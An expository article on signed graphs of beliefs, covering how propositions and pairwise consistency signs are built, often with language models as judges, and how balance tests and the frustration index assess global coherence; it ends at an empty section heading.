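# Signed graphs of consistent and inconsistent beliefs, and what they show about global coherence

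## What is a belief set, and how does it become a signed graph?

A signed belief graph is a diagram in which each point stands for one belief and each line joins two beliefs that bear on each other. A line has a plus sign if the two beliefs are consistent and a minus sign if they are not. Social psychologists took up signed graphs in the 1950s to study who likes whom. Philosophers later used similar networks to model how people weigh evidence, and researchers now have language models draw them, either from a text or from a model's own answers. It is hard to judge whether a long list of claims can all be true, and a graph replaces that question with many easier ones about two claims at a time. However, a graph with no minus signs may still represent beliefs that cannot all be true.

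### Propositions and joint satisfiability

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. "The kitchen is hot" is a proposition if everyone agrees which kitchen is meant and what temperature counts as hot. A question such as "Is the kitchen hot?" is neither true nor false, so it isn't a proposition. A belief set is the collection of propositions that a person or a language model accepts as true, as determined by a stated method.

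Propositions are jointly satisfiable, or jointly consistent, when at least one possible situation makes all of them true. For small cases a truth table settles the matter. It lists every possible situation, one per row, and shows whether each proposition is true there. Suppose a flat has a kitchen and a bedroom, each of them either hot or cold, and take three propositions:

- P: At least one of the two rooms is hot.
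- Q: The kitchen is cold.
- R: Both rooms are hot.

| Kitchen | Bedroom | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | hot | true | false | true |
| hot | cold | true | false | false |
| cold | hot | true | true | false |
| cold | cold | false | true | false |

P and Q are jointly satisfiable because both are true in the third row, and P and R are jointly satisfiable because both are true in the first. Q and R are not both true in any row, so the full set of three is not jointly satisfiable either, since adding beliefs to an inconsistent set cannot make it consistent.

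Beliefs are consistent if they could all be true in some possible situation, even if it is not the actual one. Someone who believes that the kitchen is cold and the bedroom hot, when the reverse is true, has two false but consistent beliefs. Q and R cannot both be true, so an observer who has never seen the flat can tell that a person who believes both has made a mistake. Consistency is interesting as a test largely because it can expose an error without any access to the facts, although it cannot identify which belief is false.

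### What it means for a language model to believe something

The phrase "under some stated way of finding out" matters most for language models, since people disagree about whether they have beliefs at all. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, avoid this dispute with a working definition: a model believes a proposition if it answers "yes" when asked whether the proposition is true. They say "belief" rather than "knowledge" because the answers may be wrong. In their opening example, a model answered yes to both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth", and was more confident about the spiders.

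This definition describes the model's answers and leaves open whether anything stable inside the model produces them. A model that answers yes to one wording of a proposition may not answer yes to another. Kassner and colleagues call the definition a simple, syntactic stand-in for the broader idea that an agent believes something if it acts as though it were true. They mention a stricter version that also requires the model to answer yes to paraphrases of the proposition and to its implications.

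Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, point out that prompted judgments can shift with the wording of the prompt and the conversation around it. They instead train a probe, a classifier that takes the model's internal activations for a statement and assigns probabilities to the labels "true", "false" and "neither". The belief set consists of the statements for which "true" is the most probable label. When "neither" is most probable, they count the model as suspending belief, whereas a yes/no question would force a model with no view to choose an answer. However, the probe's output depends on the labelled statements used to train it. With either method, the graph shows the beliefs that method elicited, and another method might have produced different nodes.

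### Signed graphs and coherence graphs

In mathematics, a graph is a finite collection of points together with a list of the pairs that are connected by lines, also called edges. In *Structural Balance*, Cartwright and Harary (1956) form a signed graph by marking each line as positive or negative. In their main illustration, the points are people, a positive line means liking, a negative line means disliking, and the absence of a line means indifference. They separate indifference from dislike because earlier writers had tended to confuse the absence of a relation ("not liking") with its opposite ("disliking"). The distinction also matters for beliefs, since two beliefs can be unrelated without being in conflict.

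Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, carry the definition over to beliefs. A coherence graph, in their terms, is a signed graph whose points are propositions. Two propositions are dependent if an edge joins them. A dependent pair is consistent if its edge has the sign +1 and inconsistent if the sign is −1. (Whether +1 means merely that both can be true, or that the two should stand or fall together, is a further question with large consequences.)

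To assign the signs, Huntsman and Thomas define a consistency oracle, a function that takes any two distinct propositions and returns −1 for inconsistent, 0 for independent, or +1 for consistent. "Oracle" suggests something that never errs, whereas the plainer term "consistency judge" covers any person, program or language model that assesses whether given propositions are consistent, reliably or not.

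### From sentences to edges

With a judge in hand, the construction takes four steps:

1. List the propositions, each as a sentence that makes sense by itself.
2. Decide which pairs are related.
3. Ask the judge for a sign for each related pair.
4. Record each sign as an edge, and draw nothing between unrelated pairs.

The judge's three outputs can cover the second and third steps at once, since a 0 means that the pair is unrelated. Huntsman and Thomas give a small example with five propositions about a house, written so that any reasonable judge would return the same signs:

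- a: The living room is hot.
- b: The living room is cold and the kitchen is cold.
- c: The kitchen is bright.
- d: The kitchen is hot and the bedroom is hot.
- e: The living room is bright and the bedroom is cold.

Here two propositions are related if they mention the same room. Propositions a and b both mention the living room and disagree about its temperature, so the judge returns −1. Propositions b and c both mention the kitchen, but a kitchen can be cold and bright, so that pair gets +1. Propositions a and c have no room in common and get 0. Five propositions make ten pairs, and the full set of outputs fits in a small table:

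| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| b | | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| c | | | +1 | 0 |
| d | | | | −1 |

The finished graph has seven edges, four of them positive and three negative. The three zeros leave no mark on it.

Real texts are messier to work with, mainly in the first two steps. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, used language models for most of the work of building graphs from four well-known arguments. One source was the transcript of a White House meeting in February 2025. GPT-4o listed the substantive propositions, and Huntsman then merged some of them, leaving 19, and replaced pronouns with what they referred to. Replacing the pronouns matters because "they broke it" is neither true nor false until "they" and "it" are specified.

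A second model, o3-mini, then received the list with instructions to rate the consistency of each substantively related pair from 0 to 10 and omit the rest. It was told to ignore whether either proposition is true, because two false statements can be consistent with each other. Responses vary from run to run, so Huntsman ran the request five times, kept the edges that appeared in most responses, averaged their ratings and rescaled the averages to run from −1 to +1. In later work he usually takes 25 to 50 responses and uses the median. The result is a weighted graph, in which each edge has a strength as well as a sign.

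Some edges appeared in some runs but not in others. Anyone can apply a rule like "mentions the same room", but deciding whether two beliefs are "substantively related" is a judgment call. That decision shapes the graph before the judge assigns any signs.

### No edge is not a weak plus

In pure logic, unrelated propositions are consistent. For example, "the living room is hot" and "the kitchen is bright" can both be true. A judge who asked only whether two propositions can be true together would give a plus to all three unrelated pairs in the house example. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, had ChatGPT rate pairs of claims in much this way. Their prompt gave unrelated claims a score of 10, the same as claims that agree.

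Leaving out the edge between two unrelated propositions shows that they have no bearing on each other. A plus edge would erase that information. The loss is most serious for methods that treat a plus as a reason to accept or reject two propositions together, because they would link the brightness of the kitchen to the heat of the living room for no reason. Weighted graphs can also lose the distinction between related and unrelated pairs. If the rescaling is linear, a related pair with a middling rating of 5 gets a weight of exactly 0, the same as an unrelated pair.

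A missing edge can also mean that nobody considered whether the two propositions were related. In 1992 the philosopher Paul Thagard drew a graph by hand of the decision facing the captain of the USS *Vincennes* on 3 July 1988, when an aircraft on the ship's radar might have been an attacking fighter or an airliner. By Huntsman and Thomas's count, the connected part of that graph has 21 propositions and 36 edges, out of 210 possible pairs. The drawing alone does not show which of the other 174 pairs Thagard considered.

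### Why settle for pairs?

A set of n propositions has 2ⁿ subsets, since each proposition is either in a given subset or out of it, but only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 30 propositions, that makes 1,073,741,824 subsets and 435 pairs. A judge who needed one second for each would get through the pairs in a little over seven minutes and the subsets in about 34 years. Adding a thirty-first proposition would add 30 pairs and double the number of subsets. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) calculate that what they call a small problem of 100 propositions has more than 10³⁰ ways to accept some and reject the rest, far too many for any computer to try one by one. The same 100 propositions have 4,950 pairs.

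One question about the whole list, rather than a billion, would be enough to learn whether 30 propositions are jointly consistent, if the judge could answer it reliably. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), which uses language models as judges of whole sets, reports that models can often judge a small group of claims well, but that putting every claim into one prompt becomes brittle as the list grows. Even a correct verdict of "inconsistent" on 30 claims would be of limited use, because it would not show where the conflict is. A minus sign identifies two propositions, at least one of which must be given up. However, the 435 signs do not cover conflicts that arise only among three or more propositions.

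### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in the 1940s that people's attitudes tend towards balance, so that someone who likes a friend will tend to like what the friend likes. The mathematician Frank Harary introduced the name "signed graph" in 1953, and three years later Cartwright and Harary extended Heider's idea from groups of two or three to any finite number of points. Thagard used similar networks to assess theories. His 1989 article *Explanatory coherence* sets out seven principles for when a hypothesis coheres with other propositions, including those it explains. For decades afterwards, researchers almost always built such graphs by hand, until they began using language models. Kassner and colleagues produced belief graphs by questioning a model about its own answers, and included rules that can link several statements at once. Huntsman and Thomas tested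 how well models recover a signed graph from a list of sentences. By 2026, such graphs were being used within larger systems. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a language model generates four related beliefs for each proposition under discussion and connects them with signed arrows, as a first step towards simulating a person whom others try to persuade. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) defines a graph of claims with separate edges for support and contradiction. It tests consistency only between pairs of claims, counting the graph as consistent when no contradiction edge joins two claims that are both held with confidence above a set threshold.

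## What does a plus or minus sign between two beliefs mean?

Researchers interpret the signs in two ways. On the compatibility reading, a plus means that two propositions can both be true, and a minus means that they cannot. On the same-verdict reading, a plus is a reason to accept both propositions or reject both, and a minus is a reason to accept exactly one.

Call the two propositions v and w. In logical notation, a minus on the compatibility reading is ¬(v ∧ w), "not both v and w". A plus on that reading has no formula, because it leaves every verdict open. On the same-verdict reading, a plus is v ↔ w, "v if and only if w", and a minus is v ⊕ w, "exactly one of v and w". Two propositions allow four combinations of verdicts:

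| v | w | Plus, compatibility | Minus, compatibility | Plus, same-verdict | Minus, same-verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | allowed | ruled out | allowed | ruled out |
| accept | reject | allowed | allowed | ruled out | allowed |
| reject | accept | allowed | allowed | ruled out | allowed |
| reject | reject | allowed | allowed | allowed | ruled out |

The compatibility reading rules out very little. Someone who rejects every proposition in the graph violates no edge, and a graph with only plus signs permits accepting every proposition, even when they cannot all be true together. The same-verdict reading is stronger because it gives reasons to accept propositions as well as to reject them.

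Thagard and Verbeurgt define coherence as the problem of sorting propositions into accepted and rejected so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible. They explain a minus informally by saying that if propositions v and w are inconsistent and we accept one, we should reject the other. In logical notation, this is ¬(v ∧ w). Their formal condition adds the converse, that if we reject one, we should accept the other. They describe these conditions as desirable rather than required, because it may be impossible to meet all of them at once.

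### Three rival capitals

The converse causes trouble as soon as there are three rivals. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in *Chapter 6 - Coherence*, a textbook chapter on Thagard and Verbeurgt's model, use examples about Dutch cities, which Huntsman and Thomas expanded into a graph of nine propositions. Three of the nine are:

- Amsterdam is the capital.
- The Hague is the capital.
- Nijmegen is the capital.

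Suppose a graph contains three beliefs: that the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, that it is The Hague, and that it is Nijmegen. If a country has only one capital, no two of these can both be true, so all three edges are minus. The correct verdict is to accept Amsterdam and reject the other two. On the compatibility reading, where a minus sign means that two beliefs can't both be true, this violates no edge. On the same-verdict reading, where a minus sign means that we should accept one belief and reject the other, it violates the edge between The Hague and Nijmegen, because we have rejected both.

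No other verdict does better. There are three propositions and only two verdicts to give them, so at least two propositions must get the same verdict, and a minus edge joins them. (In the vocabulary of signed graphs, the triangle is not balanced.) The number of broken edges depends only on how many capitals we accept:

| Capitals accepted | Edges broken, compatibility | Edges broken, same-verdict |
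|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 |
| one | 0 | 1 |
| two | 1 | 1 |
| three | 3 | 3 |

On the same-verdict reading, accepting two capitals is as good as accepting one, because swapping the accepted and rejected groups never changes the score. Blokpoel and van Rooij call this the symmetry property. "Amsterdam alone" therefore scores the same as "The Hague and Nijmegen, but not Amsterdam". Accepting well-observed facts in advance, the usual remedy, doesn't help here. Even with Amsterdam fixed as accepted, rejecting both rivals breaks one edge, and so does accepting one of them.

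With more than three rivals, the best score comes from accepting more than one, even though only one can be true. Accepting k of n rivals satisfies k(n − k) minus edges, one for each pair of an accepted claim and a rejected one. Adding Utrecht makes four rivals and six edges. Accepting one capital satisfies three edges, and accepting two satisfies four. With ten rivals, accepting five capitals scores best.

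The same thing happens in Huntsman and Thomas's nine-proposition graph, which has four equally good splits. Two of them put "The Hague is the capital" and "Nijmegen is the capital" on the same side, and one of those two also puts parliament in both cities.

### Contraries and contradictories

Logicians since Aristotle have distinguished contradictories from contraries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) defines contradictories as propositions that cannot both be true and cannot both be false, and contraries as propositions that cannot both be true but can both be false. "Amsterdam is the capital" and "Amsterdam is not the capital" are contradictories, while "Amsterdam is the capital" and "The Hague is the capital" are contraries, since the capital might be somewhere else. The formula v ⊕ w is correct for contradictories, but the same-verdict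 reading also applies it to contraries.

The compatibility reading, by contrast, is too permissive. It lets someone reject both "Amsterdam is the capital" and "Amsterdam is not the capital", although one of them must be true.

Plus signs have a similar problem. The traditional scheme also includes subcontraries, which can both be true but cannot both be false. In the earlier example of the two-room flat, "at least one of the two rooms is hot" and "the kitchen is cold" are subcontraries, because if neither room is hot, the kitchen must be cold. A judge would give this pair a plus because both can be true. But in three of the flat's four possible situations, exactly one of them is true, so a person with entirely correct beliefs would violate a plus that requires the same verdict on both.

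Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge part of this difficulty in an endnote, where they remark that a coherence theory of truth may need a stricter condition for minus edges, since two inconsistent propositions can never both be true. One such condition forbids accepting both ends of a minus edge and keeps the rest of the same-verdict reading as a preference. In the capitals example, the best option is then to accept exactly one city, however many rivals there are. But the preference still favors accepting one even if the list omits the right answer. Given only The Hague, Nijmegen and Utrecht, we would accept one of them, when we should reject all three.

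### From a judge's signs to a solver's formulas

Researchers can easily collect signs on one reading and compute with them on the other. In their prompt to language models, Huntsman and Thomas define "logically consistent" as "can coexist without contradiction", which is the compatibility reading. In their appendix on computing coherence, they turn each sign into an equation, using 1 for true, 0 for false, and arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. A plus becomes x_v + x_w = 0, which holds when the two values are the same, and a minus becomes x_v + x_w = 1, which holds when they differ. These equations are equivalent to v ↔ w and v ⊕ w.

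Their five propositions about a house show how much this changes. Suppose the living room is hot and bright, the kitchen is bright, and the bedroom is cold. Such a house is possible, and in it propositions a, c and e are true and b and d are false. Yet these verdicts break four of the seven equations. The plus edges b–c, b–e and c–d each join a true proposition to a false one, and the minus edge b–d joins two false ones. Accepting a, b, c and e and rejecting only d breaks just two equations, so it scores better than the correct description, even though the living room cannot be both hot (a) and cold (b).

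The conversion does not affect Huntsman and Thomas's benchmark results, because the benchmark only compares the signs a model returns with those in the original graph and does not test which propositions to accept. It is also harmless when every minus joins contradictories and every plus joins equivalent propositions. In practice it can work well for disputes with two sides. Huntsman built a graph of 14 propositions from the courtroom scene in *Inherit the Wind*, a play about a teacher on trial for teaching evolution. The best split put the defence's seven propositions on one side and the prosecution's seven on the other. Here, being on the same side only needs to mean belonging to the same case. The conversion misleads when people use the split to decide what is true and either two propositions joined by a minus could both be false or a plus means only that two claims do not conflict.

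Some prompts mix the readings before any solver is involved. Huntsman tells the model to ignore whether the propositions are true, but also to rate a pair 0 if one is true and the other false. The second instruction is wrong on the compatibility reading, because "Amsterdam is the capital" and "it is raining in Amsterdam" are compatible even on a dry day. An earlier prompt by Huntsman and colleagues contains the same instruction, and in one response ChatGPT 3.5 gave a 0 to "the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "the earth is flat". Its stated reason was that scientific evidence supports the first and contradicts the second. That is a sensible reason to accept the first and reject the second, but it does not show that they cannot both be true. ChatGPT 4 did not make this mistake in the same test.

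### When a plus means support

Defenders of the same-verdict reading can reply that a plus in Thagard's tradition was always meant to record more than compatibility. Thagard and Verbeurgt list thirteen kinds of coherence problem and the relations that produce positive constraints in each. For justifying beliefs, these include entailment and explanation. Plain consistency appears only in the entry for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes clash.

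If one proposition explains another, that is some reason to accept both or reject both. An intention to attack would explain why an aircraft ignored radio warnings, so evidence that it ignored them makes an attack more credible. The connection is weaker in reverse, because someone who concludes that the aircraft was an airliner has no reason to deny that it ignored the warnings. Thagard's theory allows for this by giving observations some acceptability of their own, which can outweigh the edge linking them to a rejected explanation.

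A minus also has a broader meaning in this tradition, because it can join two hypotheses that merely compete to explain the same evidence. Huntsman and Thomas had ChatGPT 4 rate the pairs of propositions that Thagard had joined in his graph of the *Vincennes* decision. They looked at the four largest disagreements, found the model more reasonable in each, and concluded that its performance was "superhuman". In two of the four, Thagard had put a minus between the proposition that the aircraft was taking off and another proposition, either that it was an F-14 or that it intended to attack. Both pairs are obviously compatible, but Huntsman later noted that Thagard had recognised this and treated them as inconsistent "for technical reasons". The disagreement over those two pairs therefore shows that Thagard's signs had a different meaning, and it is poor evidence that the model was the better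 judge.

The defence works for graphs in which a plus sign means that one claim explains or supports another, but not for graphs in which it means only that the two claims can both be true.

### Direction, strength and context

A single sign also doesn't show the direction of an inference. "Both rooms are hot" implies "at least one of the two rooms is hot", but not the reverse. The implication rules out accepting the first belief while rejecting the second. A plus that means "compatible" allows that combination, while a plus that means "same verdict" excludes it but also excludes rejecting the first belief and accepting the second, which is correct when exactly one room is hot.

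Huntsman and Thomas sketch a remedy in which a judge rates each pair twice, once in each order, and each rating becomes the weight of an implication. In *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences*, Hunter, Polberg and Thimm (2019) draw arrows between arguments instead of plain lines, marking support with a plus and attack with a minus. They also allow degrees of belief, and they use separate constraints to state how belief in one argument limits belief in another, so the sign doesn't have to specify the whole relationship.

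Thagard and Verbeurgt give each constraint a weight and look for the split that satisfies the greatest total weight, so a strong conflict can override several weak ones. The weight could measure how badly two propositions conflict, how sure the judge is, or how uncertain the propositions themselves are. When Huntsman and Thomas asked the model o1-mini for weights that reflected uncertainty in the propositions, it gave smaller weights when the statements were less certain. Whatever they measure, weights do not correct a wrong reading of the signs. If the edges among the three capitals have weights 3, 2 and 1, even the best same-verdict split breaks the edge with weight 1.

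Context is harder to restore, because signs depend on background assumptions. "Amsterdam is the capital" and "parliament is in The Hague" are both true of the Netherlands, but a judge who assumed that parliaments always sit in capitals would put a minus between them. All four of the best splits of Huntsman and Thomas's graph separate these two statements.

Hunter and colleagues describe two train passengers, Jack and Jill, who consider the same remarks about whether their train will be on time. Jack knows the line and distrusts the travel app, so the app's prediction doesn't affect his belief. Jill has found the app reliable, so for her the prediction supports the claim that the train will be on time. Accurate graphs of their reasoning would therefore have different edges. Even identical graphs may warrant different verdicts. Hunter and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged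 a dispute about a weather forecast differently from one about a used car, although the two had equivalent formal structures.

### Entailment, neutral and contradiction

Researchers in natural language inference also label pairs of sentences, and their labels might supply the signs for a belief graph. An annotator or a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. In the instructions for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), "entailment" means that the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" means that it is definitely false, and "neutral" means that the premise does not settle the matter.

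These labels do not correspond exactly to plus, minus and no edge, as a finer scheme shows. The linguists Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning started with sixteen possible relations between sets and discarded nine degenerate ones, as *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (2020) recounts. The table below uses the seven that remain, with word pairs from *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning* (2014). Each pair stands for two claims about the same thing, such as "it is a turtle" and "it is a reptile", with the claim on the left as the premise.

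| Relation | Example | Which claims can be true | Inference label | Compatibility sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | couch, sofa | both or neither | entailment | plus |
| entailment | turtle, reptile | both, only the second, or neither | entailment | plus |
| reverse entailment | reptile, turtle | both, only the first, or neither | neutral | plus |
| negation | able, unable | exactly one | contradiction | minus |
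| alternation | turtle, warthog | only one, or neither | contradiction | minus |
| cover | animal, non-turtle | both, or only one | neutral | plus |
| independence | turtle, pet | any combination | neutral | plus or no edge |

The same-verdict formulas are exactly right for two of the seven relations, equivalence and negation. The label "contradiction" can safely be converted to a minus on the compatibility reading, but it does not distinguish contraries from contradictories. Converting "entailment" to a plus loses its direction.

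A pair of propositions labelled "neutral" can get either a plus or no edge. In the house graph, the neutral pair "the kitchen is cold" and "the kitchen is bright" gets a plus, while the neutral pair "the living room is hot" and "the kitchen is bright" gets no edge. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which describes an influential collection of labelled pairs, calls its third category "semantic independence", a term that fits only some of these cases. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) criticises the label for combining unrelated sentences with cases in which the hypothesis is merely more specific than the premise. A graph builder therefore has to check separately whether two propositions are related before turning a neutral label into a sign.

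The order of the sentences also matters. Swapping turtle and reptile changes the label from entailment to neutral, although the edge stays the same. Contradiction should hold in either order, but models do not always apply it consistently. In a test on mathematical sentences, *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that 49 of 495 contradiction judgments changed when the order was reversed. An undirected edge can hold only one label, so anyone who builds a graph from these labels should test each pair in both orders and decide in advance what to do when the results differ.

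## What can be computed from the signs?

Once every related pair has a sign, a computer can analyze the graph without using the propositions' meanings. It can check almost instantly whether some set of verdicts satisfies every edge. If none does, it can search for the verdicts that violate the fewest edges, which is much harder. Both tasks assume the same-verdict reading, in which propositions joined by a plus should get the same verdict and those joined by a minus should get opposite verdicts.

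### Harary's balance theorem

A signed graph is balanced if its points can be split into two groups so that every plus edge lies inside a group and every minus edge runs between the groups. One group may be empty, so a graph with only plus edges is always balanced, regardless of the content of its propositions. Trying every split is impractical for large graphs, because n points have 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits. Harary showed in 1953 that this search is unnecessary, because a signed graph is balanced exactly when every cycle has an even number of minus edges. A cycle is a route along the edges that returns to its starting point and visits no other point twice.

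For one half of the proof, suppose the graph has a split of the required kind, and follow any cycle back to its starting point. Each plus edge stays within the same group, and each minus edge leads to the other group. Because the cycle ends in the group where it began, it must contain an even number of minus edges.

For the other half, suppose that every cycle has an even number of minus edges and that the graph is connected (if it isn't, the argument applies to each piece separately). Choose a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the points without forming a cycle. Put one point in group 1 and work outwards along the tree, keeping the same group across a plus edge and switching across a minus edge. This satisfies every edge of the tree. Any other edge joins two points that the tree already connects by a path, so the edge and the path together form a cycle. If the path has an even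 number of minus edges, its ends are in the same group, and the extra edge must be a plus to keep the cycle's total even. If the path has an odd number, its ends are in different groups, and the extra edge must be a minus. The split therefore satisfies that edge too.

Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026), in *Structural balance in complex networks*, warn against confusing balance with harmony, since a society divided into two hostile camps is balanced. The same warning applies to beliefs, because a person who accepts every proposition in a balanced graph has inconsistent beliefs if even one minus edge is correct. Balance means only that the conflicts divide the propositions neatly into two sides, as they did in Huntsman's graph of the courtroom scene.

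### Testing for balance

The second half of the proof is also a recipe for a test:

1. Put any point in group 1.
2. Follow edges to points that have no group yet, keeping the group across a plus and switching it across a minus.
3. When every point has a group, check the edges not yet used.
4. Call the graph balanced if all of them fit, and unbalanced if any one fails.

The test handles each point and each edge a fixed number of times, so its running time grows in proportion to n + m, where n is the number of points and m is the number of edges.

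We can test the earlier graph of five propositions about a house: a (living room hot), b (living room and kitchen cold), c (kitchen bright), d (kitchen and bedroom hot) and e (living room bright, bedroom cold). The plus edges are ae, bc, be and cd, and the minus edges are ab, bd and de. If a is in group 1, the minus edge ab puts b in group 2, and the plus edge ae puts e in group 1. From b, the plus edge bc puts c in group 2, and the minus edge bd puts d in group 1. The remaining three edges all fail, because the plus edges be and cd run between the groups and the minus edge de lies inside group 1. Any one of these failures is enough to show that the graph can't be divided this way. For example, the edge be completes the triangle a–b–e, which has an odd number of minus edges (one).

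How informative a pass is depends on how many edges the last step has to check. A connected graph with n points and m edges has n − 1 edges in its spanning tree, which leaves m − n + 1 to check. A graph without cycles leaves none, so it is balanced whatever signs its edges have, even if they are all minus.

If a coin toss decides the sign of each edge, each edge outside the tree has a one-in-two chance of agreeing with it. A connected graph with n propositions and m edges is then balanced with probability 2^−(m−n+1). This is 1/8 for the house graph and 1 in 65,536 for the connected part of Thagard's *Vincennes* graph, which has 21 propositions and 36 edges. For 30 propositions with an edge between every pair, it is 2^−406. Balance would be remarkable in that last graph but fairly ordinary in the house graph.

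Checking whether a small belief graph is balanced is often uninformative. The edge counts in the appendix to Huntsman and Thomas show that all 20 of the sparse benchmark graphs with 13 or fewer propositions are trees. A tree has no cycles, so it is balanced whatever its signs are. These graphs can still be used to test whether a model recovers the right signs.

### The frustration index

Most signed graphs with many cycles fail the test, and the frustration index, L, measures how badly. Aref and Wilson (2019), in *Balance and Frustration in Signed Networks*, call an edge frustrated under a given split if it is a plus edge between the groups or a minus edge inside one. L is the smallest number of frustrated edges across all splits. It is also the smallest number of edges whose removal or sign reversal would balance the graph.

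For the house graph, L = 2. The triangles a–b–e and b–c–d each have one minus edge, so by Harary's theorem every split breaks at least one edge in each. The triangles share no edge, so L is at least 2. Putting b, c and e in one group and a and d in the other breaks only ae and cd, so L is at most 2.

That split isn't the only one that breaks two edges. There are 16 ways to split five points, and five of them tie for best:

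| Split | Edges broken | Can the left group be all true and the right all false? | And the reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, e / d | ab, cd | no | yes |
| b, c, e / a, d | ae, cd | yes | yes |
| b, e / a, c, d | ae, bc | yes | yes |
| a, b, e / c, d | ab, bc | no | yes |
| b, c, d / a, e | be, bd | no | yes |

There are five best splits because a third triangle, b–d–e, limits the choices. It has two minus edges, so any split breaks an even number of its edges. A best split breaks one edge in each of the first two triangles and does not break de, so it must break both be and bd or neither. Breaking both gives one split, and breaking neither leaves two choices in each of the first two triangles, which gives four more.

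Three of the five splits put an incompatible pair on one side. The first and fourth put a with b, although the living room cannot be both hot and cold. The last puts b with d, which are incompatible claims about the kitchen. A person who accepted the left group in any of these three rows would hold beliefs that cannot all be true, even though no other verdicts would break fewer edges.

All five best splits separate d and e. Every other pair is together in some of the splits and apart in others, so whether a program groups a with b, or b with c, depends on which of the tied splits it returns.

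L can be larger than the number of beliefs that someone needs to give up. Removing proposition b also removes its four edges and leaves the path a–e–d–c, which is balanced because it has no cycle. Giving up one belief is therefore enough here, although L is 2. The smallest number of points whose removal produces balance is called the frustration number, and it is also hard to find in general.

### Cutting graphs and cooling magnets

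Computer scientists knew the problem of finding L as MAX-CUT, which asks how to split the points of a graph without signs into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. If every edge of a signed graph is a minus, a split satisfies exactly the edges it cuts, so L is m minus the size of the largest cut. For the triangle of three rival capitals, the largest cut contains two edges, so L = 3 − 2 = 1.

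A graph with plus edges can be converted into one with only minus edges without changing L. Each plus edge between two points v and w is replaced by a new point z and two minus edges, v–z and z–w. If v and w are in the same group, z can go in the other group and satisfy both new edges. If they are in different groups, one of the new edges breaks wherever z goes. The house graph has four plus edges, so the converted graph has nine points and eleven edges, and its largest cut contains nine of those edges.

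Physicists study the same problem in the Ising model, which Ernst Ising analysed in the 1920s to explain magnetism. Each point has a spin of +1 or −1, and each edge has a coupling that favours equal or opposite spins. If the couplings are the signs of a belief graph and the spins are the verdicts, with +1 for accept and −1 for reject, the energy is

E = −Σ σ(v,w) s(v) s(w),

where the sum runs over the edges, σ is an edge's sign and s is a point's spin. A satisfied edge contributes −1 and a broken edge contributes +1. With k broken edges the energy is k − (m − k) = 2k − m, so the lowest possible energy is 2L − m. For the house graph that is −3.

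In models of friendship, as Vaccario and colleagues point out, people can relieve the tension by changing the signs, for example by dropping a friend. In the standard Ising model, the couplings are fixed and only the spins can change. Beliefs are like the Ising model in this respect. If two propositions really are incompatible, the believer can't change that and can only revise the verdicts on them.

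### Why balance is easy and L is hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. MAX-CUT is NP-hard, so computing the frustration index is too. Testing for balance takes only linear time, although the two tasks look alike.

Spanning trees explain the difference. In a balanced graph, every spanning tree leads to the same split and no failures, so one tree is enough to test for balance. In an unbalanced graph, the number of failures depends on the tree. For the house graph, the tree used above (ab, ae, bc, bd) produced three failures, while ae, be, bc, bd produces two. L is the smallest number that any spanning tree produces. Even the house graph has 21 spanning trees, and a graph with all 435 edges among 30 points has 30²⁸.

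For planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing edges, the running time of the best methods for computing L grows only as a power of the graph's size. Aref and Wilson report that for graphs in general, even guaranteeing an answer within any fixed multiple of L is NP-hard.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, however, and researchers can solve quite large graphs exactly. Aref and Wilson give each point a variable x, which is 0 or 1 depending on its group, and each edge a variable f, which is 1 if the edge is frustrated and 0 otherwise. For a plus edge between v and w, f must be at least x(v) − x(w) and at least x(w) − x(v), so f must be 1 when the groups differ. For a minus edge, f must be at least x(v) + x(w) − 1 and at least 1 − x(v) − x(w), so f must be 1 when the groups are the same. A commercial solver then minimises the sum of the f's, discarding families of splits once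 it can show that none of them beats the best split found so far.

*Signed Network Structural Analysis and Applications with a Focus on Balance Theory* (Aref, 2019) reports that earlier exact methods could not handle graphs with a few hundred edges. The thesis's first model solved graphs with up to 3,000 edges in a few seconds, and better formulations solved graphs with 15,000 edges in under a minute on inexpensive hardware. The largest graph that Aref and Wilson solved, built from votes on who should become a Wikipedia administrator, has 7,112 points and 99,917 edges. Solving it took 9.3 hours on a machine with 32 processors and gave an L of 14,532.

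The best split can be as informative as L. For a graph of the 100 members of the 108th US Senate, with signs inferred from the bills they co-sponsored, L was 331 out of 2,461 edges. L averaged about 966 when Aref and Wilson shuffled the signs at random. The best split matched party membership for 90 of the 100 senators, although the solver used no party data.

Belief graphs so far have been tiny by comparison. Huntsman and Thomas note that exact solutions are always feasible for graphs like theirs. Their largest has 23 propositions, and so 4,194,304 possible splits. The difficulty of finding exact solutions matters more for claims about minds. Thagard and Verbeurgt observe that a person has thousands or millions of beliefs, and call the intractability of coherence "potentially disturbing" for the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together.

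### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

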